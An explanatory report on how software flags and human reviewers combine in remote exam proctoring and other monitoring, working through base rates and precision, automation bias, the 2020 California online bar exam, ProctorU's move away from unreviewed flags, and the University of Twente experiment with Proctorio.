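# Human review of AI alerts in high-stakes remote monitoring

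## How software flags and human reviewers work together

Remote monitoring means watching people or places from a distance through cameras, microphones and other sensors. Test companies use it to supervise exams taken at home, schools to look for guns in camera footage, and cardiology services to follow the heartbeats of patients at home. Police departments use it to locate gunfire, and police and border agencies use it to match faces against stored photographs. Most of what the sensors record is uneventful. An exam company may hold thousands of hours of video that contain only a few minutes of cheating. Many operators therefore use software to flag moments that look suspicious, and a person decides what they mean.

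Both the software and the human reviewer make mistakes. A wrong alert can deprive an honest candidate of a qualification or bring armed police into a school, and a missed one can leave a dangerous heart rhythm untreated. How often each happens depends on how the two sets of mistakes combine, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

### From the sensor to the appeal

In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) describe how their employer, Duolingo, looks for people who copy answers from hidden notes during the Duolingo English Test, which is taken at home. The system records how long each key stays down and how much time passes before the next one. A model then scores the typing rhythm of the whole response, since people who transcribe a text type differently from people who compose one.

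The software flags a moment, session or person as suspicious when the score reaches a set threshold. Duolingo's researchers worked with a threshold at which they expected to flag about 1% of the test takers who were not copying. A flag is not a finding, and it goes into a review queue, which has rules for the order and deadlines of reviews. A reviewer then looks at the flagged material and accepts, rejects or escalates the flag. At Duolingo, the reviewer is a trained proctor (an exam supervisor) who watches the recording after the test and looks for evidence other than the typing score, such as odd eye movements. The proctor may accept the flag if there is such evidence and is supposed to reject it if there is none. Borderline and complex cases go to a secondary review.

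Escalation means passing an accepted flag to someone who can act on it, such as police, a doctor or an exam board. In this example, the action is a decision about whether the candidate gets a certified score, and an appeal may follow. Appeals are much more useful in some systems than in others. An exam candidate can contest a decision and perhaps get the score back, but an appeal can't undo a police response that has already happened, so in a gun-detection system nearly all of the protection against error has to come before escalation.

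Some thresholds are set by expert agreement rather than from an estimate of error. *Efficiency, Usability, and Outcomes of Proctored Next-Level Exams for Proficiency Testing*, a study of remote exams in primary care education, describes software that added 0.1 to a candidate's suspicion rating for every suspicious event, such as a switch to another browser. A group of experts had agreed that a rating of 0.5 or higher would count as suspicious, so five browser switches would be enough, whatever the reason for them. This kind of cut-off is easy to explain to candidates, but it provides no estimate of how many honest people will reach it.

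### Three designs

Operators can combine software and people in several ways, three of which matter here. In software-only flagging, the provider sends out flags that no trained reviewer has checked. For example, a university lecturer might receive a list of flagged students and have to work out alone what it means. In live human monitoring, people watch the feed in real time and can step in during the event. In software flagging with a review queue, a trained reviewer checks the flags and passes only the accepted ones to whoever acts on them.

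Writers on exams use slightly different categories. *Emerging trends of online assessment systems in the emergency remote teaching period* describes "semi-automatic" monitoring, in which the system detects possible fraud and a human decides whether the student cheated. This is close to the review queue, and it was the most common arrangement in the survey, with 13 systems (59.1%). Another 4 systems (18.2%) were fully automatic, meaning the machine also made the decision. Full automation goes further than software-only flagging, where a human still decides but without a trained reviewer's help.

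The same survey puts recordings that a person watches after the exam in a separate category. A UK government study, *Remote invigilation within vocational and technical qualifications*, likewise presents a choice between "live" and "record and review" systems. Someone who watches a whole recording does the same work as a live proctor, but too late to intervene. Some systems mix the two approaches. Honorlock, a proctoring company, has its software alert a remote proctor during the exam, who then attends to that one student. The proctor is in effect working through a review queue, with only moments to respond to each alert.

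### Four measures of error

Comparing these designs requires four quantities. The base rate (π) is the share of all monitored cases that are real events. Sensitivity (s) is the share of real events that the system flags. The false positive rate (f) is the share of cases with no real event that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real events, which is usually what the person receiving a flag wants to know.

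Precision follows from the other three. Of all the cases monitored, a share πs are real events with a flag, and a share (1−π)f are innocent cases with a flag. Dividing the real flags by all the flags gives

precision = πs / (πs + (1−π)f)

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for turning the probability of a flag given an event into the probability of an event given a flag. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they skip this step and assume that a low false positive rate means most flags are right. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the healthy is a far larger group than 99% of the sick.

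He was writing about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, but his calculation applies to any system that watches for rare events. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which shows up in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, has a precision of 66%. If its sensitivity falls to 0.7, precision drops to 58%. If it still catches every intrusion but its false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. When events are rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on sensitivity, so a vendor's claim that its software catches nearly everything is little help in judging whether a given flag is correct.

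Monitoring may lower the base rate of cheating. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* notes that proctoring is meant to deter cheating as well as detect it, and reports a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which people did modestly better on unproctored tests than on proctored ones (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). This fits the idea that supervision stops some cheating, though the tests may not have measured the same thing in both conditions. If monitoring does deter people, a larger share of the same software's flags will be false, because fewer candidates will be cheating.

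### A worked example with 10,000 exams

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 two-hour exam sessions, and 1% of them involve misconduct. The software has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. These figures and those for the reviewer below are illustrative.

The software flags 80 of the 100 sessions with misconduct and 495 of the 9,900 honest sessions. Under software-only flagging, the company sends out all 575 flags, of which 14% are correct.

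If a reviewer accepts 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones, 72 real flags and about 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to 59%.

| | Sessions with misconduct | Honest sessions | Share with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Sessions that the software flags | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flags that the reviewer accepts | 72 | about 50 | 59% |

The reviewer has correctly cleared about 445 honest candidates but has also cleared 8 who cheated. On most views of how harmful a false accusation is, that is a good trade-off. The accepted flags are still not a safe basis for automatic punishment, since about two in five concern honest people.

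Of the 100 real cases, 28 go undetected. The software never flagged 20 of them, and the reviewer wrongly rejected the other 8. A better reviewer could recover those 8. Reviewing only flagged sessions can also remove false alarms, but even a perfect reviewer would miss the 20 unflagged cases because they never reach the queue.

Medical statisticians call this structure series testing, in which only patients with a positive first test take a second one. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the general formulas. If both tests must be positive, the two sensitivities multiply, which here gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The false positive rates also multiply, giving 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or half of one per cent of the honest candidates. The second stage therefore lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers sensitivity unless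 the second test has perfect sensitivity. An older name for the arrangement is the "believe-the-negative rule", because a negative result at the first stage is final.

Doctors who test in series usually begin with a highly sensitive test, which misses few cases, and then use a highly specific one, which gives few false positives, to check the positive results. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes this as the usual practice and cites HIV testing as the best-known case. The same reasoning favours a low alert threshold in monitoring software, as long as reviewers can handle the longer queue. Operators can calculate the best threshold from how serious missed events and false alarms are.

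Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions is one of the few ways a company can learn how much its software misses, because the queue of flagged sessions contains no evidence of missed cases. It is an impractical way to catch cheats. The 20 missed cases are spread among 9,425 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer opening sessions at random would go through about 470 for each one with misconduct. But reviewers who see only flagged sessions can report fewer false alarms each year while the number of missed cases grows.

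### What the designs cost in labour

The main argument for the review queue is that it saves labour. At six minutes each, 575 reviews take about 58 hours. Watching 10,000 two-hour sessions live would take 2,500 hours, more than forty times as long, assuming each proctor watches eight candidates at a time. Honorlock says that a live proctor could be watching up to 10 students, which would reduce the total to 2,000 hours, and that such a proctor may tire and miss violations. Honorlock is not a neutral source, because it sells a competing service, but its figure is similar to the assumed eight.

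The six-minute review time is also an assumption, and more depends on it. Reviewers can work that quickly only if the flag points to a particular moment in the recording. If the software flagged whole sessions and reviewers had to watch each one in full, the work would rise to 1,150 hours and most of the advantage would be lost. The workload also depends on the false positive rate. Of the 575 reviews, 495 are of honest candidates, so halving that rate would remove 43% of the work.

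Companies that sell several designs describe the same constraint. Meazure Learning's *Proctoring in Focus, Part 2* says that the company's live and reviewed services can handle more than 30,000 exams a day, given enough notice, and that its record-only service has unlimited capacity. Unlike recording, which needs servers, live watching and review need trained people. The total hours aren't enough to work out how long any one flag will wait, because flags may arrive in bunches, but there are formulas for estimating waiting times.

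The two methods also divide reviewers' attention differently. A live proctor watching eight candidates for two hours can give each one an average of fifteen minutes of attention, while reviewers working from the queue give each flagged candidate six minutes of undivided attention and the rest none. Live proctors therefore have some chance of noticing the 20 cases that the software missed. The size of that chance would have to be measured, since the arithmetic alone cannot show that people watching many dull feeds at once would do better than the software.

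### When the software and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The worked example assumes that reviewer errors are independent of software errors. If a reviewer would wrongly judge 10% of all honest sessions to be cheating, the example assumes the same rate for the honest sessions that the software flagged. This assumption is doubtful because a candidate who keeps glancing down at permitted scratch paper may look like a cheat to both the software and the reviewer.

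Böttcher and colleagues also assume independence in their formulas. They note that medical researchers commonly do so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how their tests depend on one another. They also point to a set of inequalities that bound the result when independence fails. In the exam example, these bounds are tight for real cases and wide for honest sessions. Among the 100 real cases, the software would flag 80 and the reviewer, if shown all 100, would accept 90, so between 70 and 80 would be both flagged and accepted, and dependence makes little difference. Among the 9,900 honest sessions, the software would flag 495 and the reviewer, if shown them all, would wrongly accept 990, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 495. The removal of false alarms, which is the main benefit people expect from human review, is therefore the part of the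 calculation that depends most on independence.

According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests tend to agree, the second detects a larger share of the real cases among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative. A reviewer's success with flagged exam cheats, who may well be the blatant ones, is therefore a poor guide to how that reviewer would do with cheats the software missed. A related problem arises in studies where whether patients get the second test depends on their first result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* reports that analysts who do not allow for this selection generally get biased estimates of accuracy, and that the size of the bias depends partly on how strongly the two tests are linked.

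Face recognition research provides direct evidence that software and human errors are correlated. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, most of them pairs of different people that commercial software had scored as similar. The volunteers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band of scores and 21% of those in the highest. Exam video is a different task, and trained reviewers would probably do better, so these rates should not be applied to it directly. As an illustration, though, if the reviewer in the exam example accepted 21% of the false flags instead of 10%, about 104 honest candidates would remain under suspicion, and precision would drop from 59% to 41%.

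The volunteers in that experiment did not see what the software had decided. Reviewers at work usually know that the software has raised a flag, and that knowledge can create a further dependence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough checking. The classic account comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six events that the aid failed to announce, these students missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed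 it 3.92 times on average. Yet the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so the experiment does not justify removing the aid.

Skitka calls the two kinds of mistake omission errors and commission errors. A reviewer who accepts a false flag without checking it makes a commission error. Omission errors are harder to avoid in a review queue than they were in the simulator, where the students could have looked at their gauges. A reviewer who receives only flagged sessions cannot notice an unflagged one, however alert the reviewer is.

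Blind faith in the machine does not seem to fully explain why people follow its mistakes. Skitka's students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still followed its wrong instructions. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explaining the software's reasoning is often not enough to improve decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust. Putting more effort into verification did reduce complacency. A queue with low precision may instead lead reviewers to trust alerts too little. Axelsson believed that operators who meet mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore all of them, though he relied on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer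 security.

Duolingo tries to make verification part of a proctor's job by requiring the proctor to find independent evidence before accepting a flag. Belzak and colleagues planted false flags among the real ones and found that this rule does not always work.

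## The 2020 California bar exam and ProctorU: false flags and flags nobody read

An exam body can count how many flags remain after each stage of review, even without planting flags it knows are false, as Duolingo could. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, held its first online bar exam on 5 and 6 October 2020, and the numbers for each stage came out over the next three months. The exam used software from ExamSoft that recorded candidates through their webcams and then searched the recordings for suspicious behaviour.

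When it announced the results, the State Bar of California reported 9,301 examinees, of whom 8,920 sat the exam online. The other 381 presumably went to test centres. According to the State Bar's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020), these stayed open for some candidates with disabilities and for people with no quiet room at home. The right denominator for the flag rate is 8,920, because the software could flag only people who sat the exam online, though some press reports compare the flags with the larger total.

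### From 3,190 flags to 47 violations

The recordings of 3,190 online candidates had flags. The State Bar sent violation notices to 432 of those candidates. By 8 January 2021, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*, the State Bar had upheld 47 of the notices and six were still pending.

| Stage | Candidates | Share of previous stage | Share of online candidates |
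|---|---|---|---|
| Sat the exam online | 8,920 | – | 100% |
| Had a flag | 3,190 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Lost the case | 47 | 10.9% | 0.5% |

Of the 3,190 flagged candidates, 47 (1.5%) had a confirmed violation. If all six pending cases went against the candidates, the share would rise only to 1.7%.

Many of the flags probably recorded real events. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) lists food, phones and gazing off-screen among the triggers. Teresa Ruano, a State Bar spokeswoman, said some candidates had brought food, drinks or digital clocks into the room, which a live proctor would normally have stopped at the door of a test centre. The rules were also easy to break by accident. The State Bar of California banned even water from the room, and warned candidates that they might receive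 a notice if a pet came in or the webcam was not centred on their face.

It is unclear how many people had looked at the recordings before the count stood at 3,190. Before the exam, the State Bar promised that any issue the software flagged would go through at least four layers of human review before a final finding, according to a letter that Cantil-Sakauye (2020), then the state's chief justice, forwarded to law school deans. Proctors working for ExamSoft's partners would do two, and State Bar reviewers would do at least two more. If the 3,190 are what remained after the proctors' two rounds, the software must have flagged more people at the start, and the 1.5% measures the software and the hired proctors together. Press reports mostly treat the 3,190 as the software's own output.

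Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) reports that ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, described a different arrangement, in which the human reviewer has "no idea what the AI said". The digital rights group EFF quotes the company telling US senators that its partner's proctors also flag anomalies themselves, and that a second person reviews any discrepancy. Blind review is a sensible defence against automation bias, but proctors who can add flags as well as remove them may make the queue longer. EFF asked why nearly all the flags were still false if people had examined them carefully, and neither account explains this well.

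The State Bar said that its staff reviewed the flagged videos before sending notices, but Erin Joyce, a lawyer for several candidates, told the ABA Journal that notices went out without any human review, to save time. Her account is hard to accept in full because 2,758 people were removed from the list before the notices went out, though some notices may have followed very little checking.

Management staff then reviewed the 432 cases and upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, a legal standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) reports that they threw out notices with insufficient evidence, so some of the people they cleared may have cheated. The 47 had not necessarily cheated either. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes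 in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) reports that their violations included leaving the camera's view and having food or drink in the room. The share of flags that pointed to actual cheating could therefore be higher or lower than 1.5%.

If the 47 were the only real violations among the flags, the system wrongly flagged 3,143 people, at least 35% of the online candidates who had done nothing wrong. At that false positive rate, even if 1% of candidates had cheated and the system had caught them all, fewer than 3% of those flagged would have been cheaters.

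Before the exam, the ACLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation, objected to the plan. It told the state's Supreme Court that human review would not fix biased software because reviewers tend to defer to the software, which is in effect automation bias. The State Bar's reviewers rejected more than 98% of the flags, so they did not defer in this way. The ACLU also feared that face recognition would fail more often on candidates of colour and so expose them to closer scrutiny. The overall totals are not broken down by race, so they can't show whether this happened.

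The count also can't show how much cheating the system missed, because it includes no check of the 5,730 candidates without flags. If none of them broke the rules, the 47 confirmed violations were all there were, but if 1% did, the flags missed another 57 people and sensitivity was about 45%. ExamSoft's proctors may have watched some or all of the unflagged recordings, but proctors miss violations too. A firmer estimate needs candidates who are known to have cheated, as in an experiment at the University of Twente.

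The State Bar's director of admissions, Amy Nuñez, told Bloomberg Tax that "3,000-plus flags was not alarming" given the volume of applicants. But the number of applicants doesn't explain why more than a third of them were flagged. The length of the exam explains more. Candidates had to stay in view for 9.5 hours over two days. If each hour carried an independent 4.6% chance of a flag, 36% of candidates would be flagged by the end. The hours weren't fully independent, since a problem such as a forbidden clock on the wall could last all day. The State Bar could also have argued that a low threshold does little harm when reviewers remove false flags before candidates hear about them, as they did in 2,758 cases.

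### What a notice cost, and why other states sent fewer

For the 432 candidates, the harm began with the notice, which made an allegation rather than a finding and gave them ten days to reply. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that sanctions could range from a warning to a score of zero for the whole exam, and could include a mark against the candidate's character, which the state assesses before licensing a lawyer. One recipient, Reginald Dulaney, was accused of using an electronic device. His laptop had crashed during the first essay, and he had spent nearly three hours on the phone seeking technical help.

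By January the State Bar had cleared 379 people, or 88% of those it had notified. Many had already hired lawyers, and one lawyer, Megan Zavieh, had taken on 19 clients by mid-December. The State Bar at first said candidates who were still contesting a notice could not take the next exam, in February. Law school deans objected, and by the end of December the State Bar had agreed to let these candidates register.

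The State Bar classed some violations, including leaving the camera's view, as "indisputable", and candidates could not contest these at a hearing. Faulty software can easily produce such an allegation. Joyce said that one of her clients received a notice because the face recognition software had marked him "not present" during exams he completed, and the State Bar later cleared him. Without a hearing, the staff review was the main protection for candidates facing these allegations.

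Other states used the same kind of remote exam and reported far fewer cases. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 candidates (0.25%) and had closed nine of those cases by January. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices among its 1,116 online candidates (under 1.8%), compared with 4.8% in California. Florida said only that it had a "relatively small number" among 2,186 candidates. Differences in honesty alone are unlikely to explain California's higher rate.

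A better explanation is that each state decided what counted as a violation. ExamSoft gave its clients the basic parameters for flagging and let them set the rules. Greg Sarab, the head of a rival software company, suggested to the ABA Journal that some states had ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that other states sent notices for. The software may have flagged just as many people elsewhere, but neither New York nor ExamSoft would say how many candidates were initially flagged. Florida's staff reviewed every flagged video before deciding which cases to investigate further. California says it did much the same, but it seems to have required much less evidence to send a notice than to uphold one, and 379 candidates received notices before being cleared.

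### ProctorU stops selling unreviewed flags

California's reviewers had time set aside to look at flags, but ProctorU, a proctoring company that is part of Meazure Learning, sold a basic service that left this work to university lecturers. In May 2021, ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop offering software-only flagging and move existing customers to services with human proctors by the 2021/22 academic year.

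ProctorU's main reason was that institutions reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. The company also said that the flags included students rubbing their eyes and dogs barking, which a trained person would dismiss at once. It added that the service created too much work for teaching staff.

Sources describe the 11% figure differently. *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work* (McFarland, 2021), by ProctorU's chief executive, applies it to all the sessions the company had recorded. EFF quotes a version in which about 10% of faculty members review the video. If lecturers watched 11% of all recordings and chose the flagged ones, they might have covered most of the flags. The announcement is the most specific of the three accounts, so it is probably the best guide, but ProctorU did not publish the data behind it.

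ProctorU also cited a University of Iowa audit in which only 14% of flagged sessions had been reviewed. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) summarises the audit and recommends consistent review of alerts from Proctorio, a competing product. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reports that the university's online education office had offered to review alerts for lecturers, which ProctorU did not mention. The 14% applies only to the courses of the 73% of lecturers who declined. The office reviewed more than 90% of alerts in the other courses. If the two groups of courses produced alerts in proportion to their numbers of lecturers, the rate for the whole university was around 35%.

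The full result is more useful than the 14% alone because it compares two groups at the same university using the same software. The share of alerts reviewed was more than six times as high when an office had agreed to review them. The audit covered courses from autumn 2019, so the sudden move online during the pandemic can't explain the result. The lecturers who accepted help may have differed from those who declined, but that matters little here because the office did the reviewing. Iowa then made central review the default. The audit did not measure whether the office's judgements were correct.

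Lecturers left flags unread partly because they lacked time. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours, which appears to cover the whole class at 3.6 minutes per student. If the software flagged a third of the recordings, a lecturer who opened only those would need about three hours at the same speed, which is still a lot to add to marking. Training is another problem. McFarland conceded that even people are not always good at telling cheating from normal behaviour on video.

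McFarland also claimed that faculty members receive 85% fewer flagged incidents when a proctor is involved. That reduction is plausible, but it is little evidence of accuracy. A proctor who discarded 85% of the flags in the worked example at random would also send the lecturer 85% fewer, but would lose 68 of the 80 real cases. Live proctors can also reduce the number by telling a student to put a phone away before there is anything to report. McFarland did not say how much each of these effects contributed.

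ProctorU had an obvious interest in concluding that software needs people, because it sells human proctoring. Human review was already a paid extra in this market. The privacy group EPIC (2020) noted that Examity, another proctoring company, included a human audit of the software's findings only in the premium version of its automated service. Meazure Learning still uses the argument in its advertising, where *What Human Proctors Offer That Software Can’t* says that AI proctoring produces up to 30% false positives. On the other hand, ProctorU was giving up a product it could sell without hiring anyone, and the Iowa figures, which come from auditors with nothing to sell, also support its conclusion.

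California and Iowa had different failures. In California, most of the flags were wrong, and reviewers had to open about 68 of them for each violation they confirmed. Better software or a higher threshold would have reduced that work. In Iowa, the university assigned the review to people who had other jobs, and more accurate software would not by itself have made them open the recordings. The two failures can make each other worse, since a lecturer who has watched dozens of recordings flagged for barking dogs has less reason to open the next one.

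The effect of an unread flag depends on how the lecturer treats it. Suppose lecturers in the worked example read 11% of the flags. If they ignore the rest, they see only about 9 of the 80 real cases, and the sensitivity of the whole system falls from 80% to about 9%, even if they judge every flag they read correctly. If they treat the unread flags as proof, they punish about 440 honest students. EFF asserted that lecturers were punishing students based on unwatched flags, perhaps most of the time. The review rate can't establish this, because it doesn't show what lecturers did with the other 89%.

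### Who reviews the flags now

After the change, ProctorU kept its software but added human review. Higher Ed Dive reports that a trained proctor and one other person had to verify suspicious behaviour before the lecturer received a report, and that the lecturer still made the final decision. The company planned more than six weeks of training for every proctor, according to The College Post. EFF worried that lecturers might then trust the company's reports without checking them, which would mean deferring to the proctors instead of the software.

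The arrangement appears to have lasted. *Online Proctoring with ProctorU*, a University of Connecticut guide for instructors revised in August 2025, describes a live proctor who checks each student's identity and watches the student and the screen during the exam.

Proctorio uses essentially the division of work that ProctorU abandoned. In reply to questions from US senators, Proctorio (2021) stressed that its customers' staff, not the company, review the flags and make the decisions. Chico State, a Californian university, likewise expects instructors to review flagged activity themselves after the exam, according to its undated *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*. Whether this works depends on what the university does with the flags. A customer can make it work by assigning the review to specific staff, as Iowa did with its central office.

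Other companies fall between the two. Honorlock promotes a mix of software flags and human proctors, whose feedback can train the software to raise fewer false flags. The University of Iowa now lists Honorlock among its exam services and still offers its own integrity review of recorded sessions, so a customer can keep a review office even when the vendor has proctors. In 2021, ExamSoft had its partner's proctors review the evidence before the client's staff did. Only the Connecticut guide is dated as late as 2025, so for the other companies the division of work in 2025 and 2026 is partly inferred from older or undated descriptions. With all of these companies, the institution decides whether a student cheated, but they differ in whether a trained person looks at the evidence first.

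## The University of Twente experiment: cheating that software and reviewers missed

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, describes a trial in which 30 computer science students sat a remote exam under Proctorio. Proctorio's customers review its flags themselves. The researchers told six students to cheat, so they could count how many cheaters the software missed, which the State Bar of California could not do. They told another five to be honest but act nervously, to see whether fidgeting and muttering would set off false alarms. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

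The six cheaters devised their own methods and could discuss them with one another. Some got answers from friends during the test, some looked things up in parts of the computer that the exam software could not monitor, and one used paper notes and a phone. The researchers had asked them to focus on technical methods because a smaller trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect traditional ones such as cheat sheets.

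### How Proctorio scores suspicion

Proctorio monitors sound, video and keyboard use, and gives each recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100. The level depends partly on behaviours such as head and eye movement, noise, copying and pasting, or leaving the room, and the teacher can change how much each one counts. It also depends on abnormalities, which are differences between a student's behaviour and the group average, and the teacher can switch each type on or off. Because students are compared with their group, fidgeting may raise a student's suspicion level more in a calm class than in a restless one.

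By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or above is high. Customers can change these boundaries. The bands come with no estimate of how many honest people will fall into each.

The researchers scored the recordings with three sets of weights. The default set gave most behaviours a weight of 1 and ignored keystrokes. The second tripled the weight of sound. The third doubled the weight of copying and pasting and gave keystrokes a weight of 2. Bergmans and colleagues designed the last two sets knowing who had cheated, to find out how well the software could do at its best.

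### What the software flagged

With the default weights, no student scored in the high band, so the software flagged none of the six cheaters and none of the 24 honest students. The cheaters scored between 13 and 48. The highest score, 51, went to an honest student who had not been asked to act nervously.

This result depends on the threshold. Three of the six cheaters were in the medium band, so a threshold of 36 would have caught them. It would also have flagged six honest students, a false positive rate of 25%. If both rates held in an exam where 1% of candidates cheated, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. Moving the threshold can't help much because the scores barely separate the two groups. A randomly chosen cheater from this experiment would have a higher score than a randomly chosen honest student about 59% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

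A low threshold can also produce more cases than an institution can judge. At Tilburg University, also in the Netherlands, Univers counted 408 official reports in 2019 and 3,425 in 2020, after online proctoring began. The economics school's backlog grew so large that its examination board pardoned all students still waiting for results after a certain date.

The adjusted weights did slightly better. Each of the two sets put three cheaters in the high band, along with three honest students. The researchers then tried to find settings for each cheater that would lift that person into the top fifth of scores, which the technical university in Eindhoven recommends always reviewing. No combination worked for three of the six. Success with the other three is weak evidence that this approach would work in future exams, because the researchers had fitted the settings to people they already knew were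 cheating.

Eindhoven's rule fixes the size of the review queue, regardless of how many candidates cheat. If 1% cheat, at least 95% of the candidates in the top fifth will be honest, even if the software ranks every cheater first.

### How the score directed the reviewers

Six staff members reviewed the recordings, and each student had one reviewer. They didn't know who had cheated, but they could see Proctorio's scores and the moments it had marked. The score determined how closely they were supposed to watch. In the table, students who restarted the exam appear under their highest score.

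| Suspicion level | Planned review | Cheaters | Honest students | Students suspected of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Whole recording | 3 | 9 | 1 cheater, 1 honest student |
| 21 to 30 | Every marked peak | 2 | 10 | None |
| 20 or below | Spot check | 1 | 5 | None |

The Twente staff opened every recording, not only the flagged ones, so they caught a cheater the software had missed. They cleared the other five cheaters. Three of those five had scores too low for a full viewing, including the one who scored 13 and got only a spot check. Their low scores therefore kept them from being flagged and from being watched closely.

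Watching more footage might not have exposed the cheaters, since the reviewers cleared two of the three whose recordings they were meant to watch in full. Laptop cameras don't show what students do below chest height, so a careful student could use a phone or notes out of sight. The room scan at the start was often blurred or left out the desk.

Watching whole recordings also bored the reviewers so much that all of them switched to clicking through the highlights in Proctorio's report. This made their judgement even less independent of the software than planned. Many of the highlights didn't help, because they showed students reacting to outside noise, being restless or looking down to work out an answer on paper.

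Technical trouble may have misled both the software and the staff. The three highest scores belonged to students who had restarted the exam at least twice. One was the cheater the reviewers caught, and another was the nervous, honest student they wrongly suspected. A student with several recordings has several chances of a high score, and repeated restarts can look suspicious in themselves. Only four students restarted, though, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

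### How much six cheaters can prove

Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity "very close to zero", but six cheaters are too few to support that. The software caught none of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 46% for its sensitivity. The upper limit is the sensitivity s at which the software would miss all six with a probability of 2.5%, so (1 − s)⁶ = 0.025 and s is about 0.46. The reviewers caught one of the six, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 64%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better than the software at detecting cheating.

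The absence of false flags among the 24 honest students is also weak reassurance, because it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting exercises from AI cheating, uses the same kind of exact bound and notes that a small sample may be unable to establish a low rate even when the event never occurs in it. The researchers would have needed 36 cheaters, with none caught, to bring the upper limit for Proctorio's sensitivity below 10%.

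Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the six cheaters were independent cases. The cheaters had compared ideas, and several chose much the same approach. If the software could not detect that approach, it would miss everyone who used it.

The Cheat Sheet's newsletter issue *Interview with an Essay Mill Founder* counts at least four cheaters who used a technique that proctoring companies found nearly impossible to detect at the time, though newer software has reduced its success. It also criticizes the researchers for excluding cheat sheets because they were too hard to detect and not trying open collaboration because it was too easy. These are fair objections to using the result as an estimate for ordinary exams. The students had unusual technical skill, and they faced no penalty if the reviewers caught them, which may have made them calmer than real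 cheaters. Bergmans and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they point out that the students were paid and took their roles seriously. The cheater who used notes and a phone also escaped both the software and the reviewer without any special skill.

In response, Proctorio spokesman David Lux referred Motherboard, Vice's technology site, to three studies he described as multi-disciplinary and "with a more robust sample size". Motherboard found that none was a controlled experiment. The studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate cheating and students' attitudes, and none tested whether the software caught cheaters. They could still support the claim that monitoring discourages cheating.

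### Detection and deterrence

A camera can deter cheating without detecting any. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 would cheat if nobody were watching, and 15 of them decide not to because of the webcam. The average score will probably fall, even if the software misses all five who still cheat. Those five are probably the ones most confident in their methods, so the Twente cheaters may resemble them more than they resemble the average student.

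Most of the Twente participants believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, and the researchers compared the software to a placebo. The comparison is apt, but a deterrent that depends on students' beliefs may weaken as they learn what the software misses.

Good evidence for deterrence comes from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, where Pernías, Sabater-Grande and co-authors ran a randomised experiment during a real economics exam in January 2021. Of 412 students, 220 had to keep their webcams on in a video call and 192 did not. The filmed group scored about a third of a standard deviation lower, or roughly a quarter after adjustment for earlier marks and other differences. Both groups took about the same time and skipped about as many questions, which counts against anxiety as the main explanation. The exam used no software to flag suspicious behaviour, so an ordinary video call was apparently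 enough to deter cheating. However, there were some signs that the call affected only first-year students.

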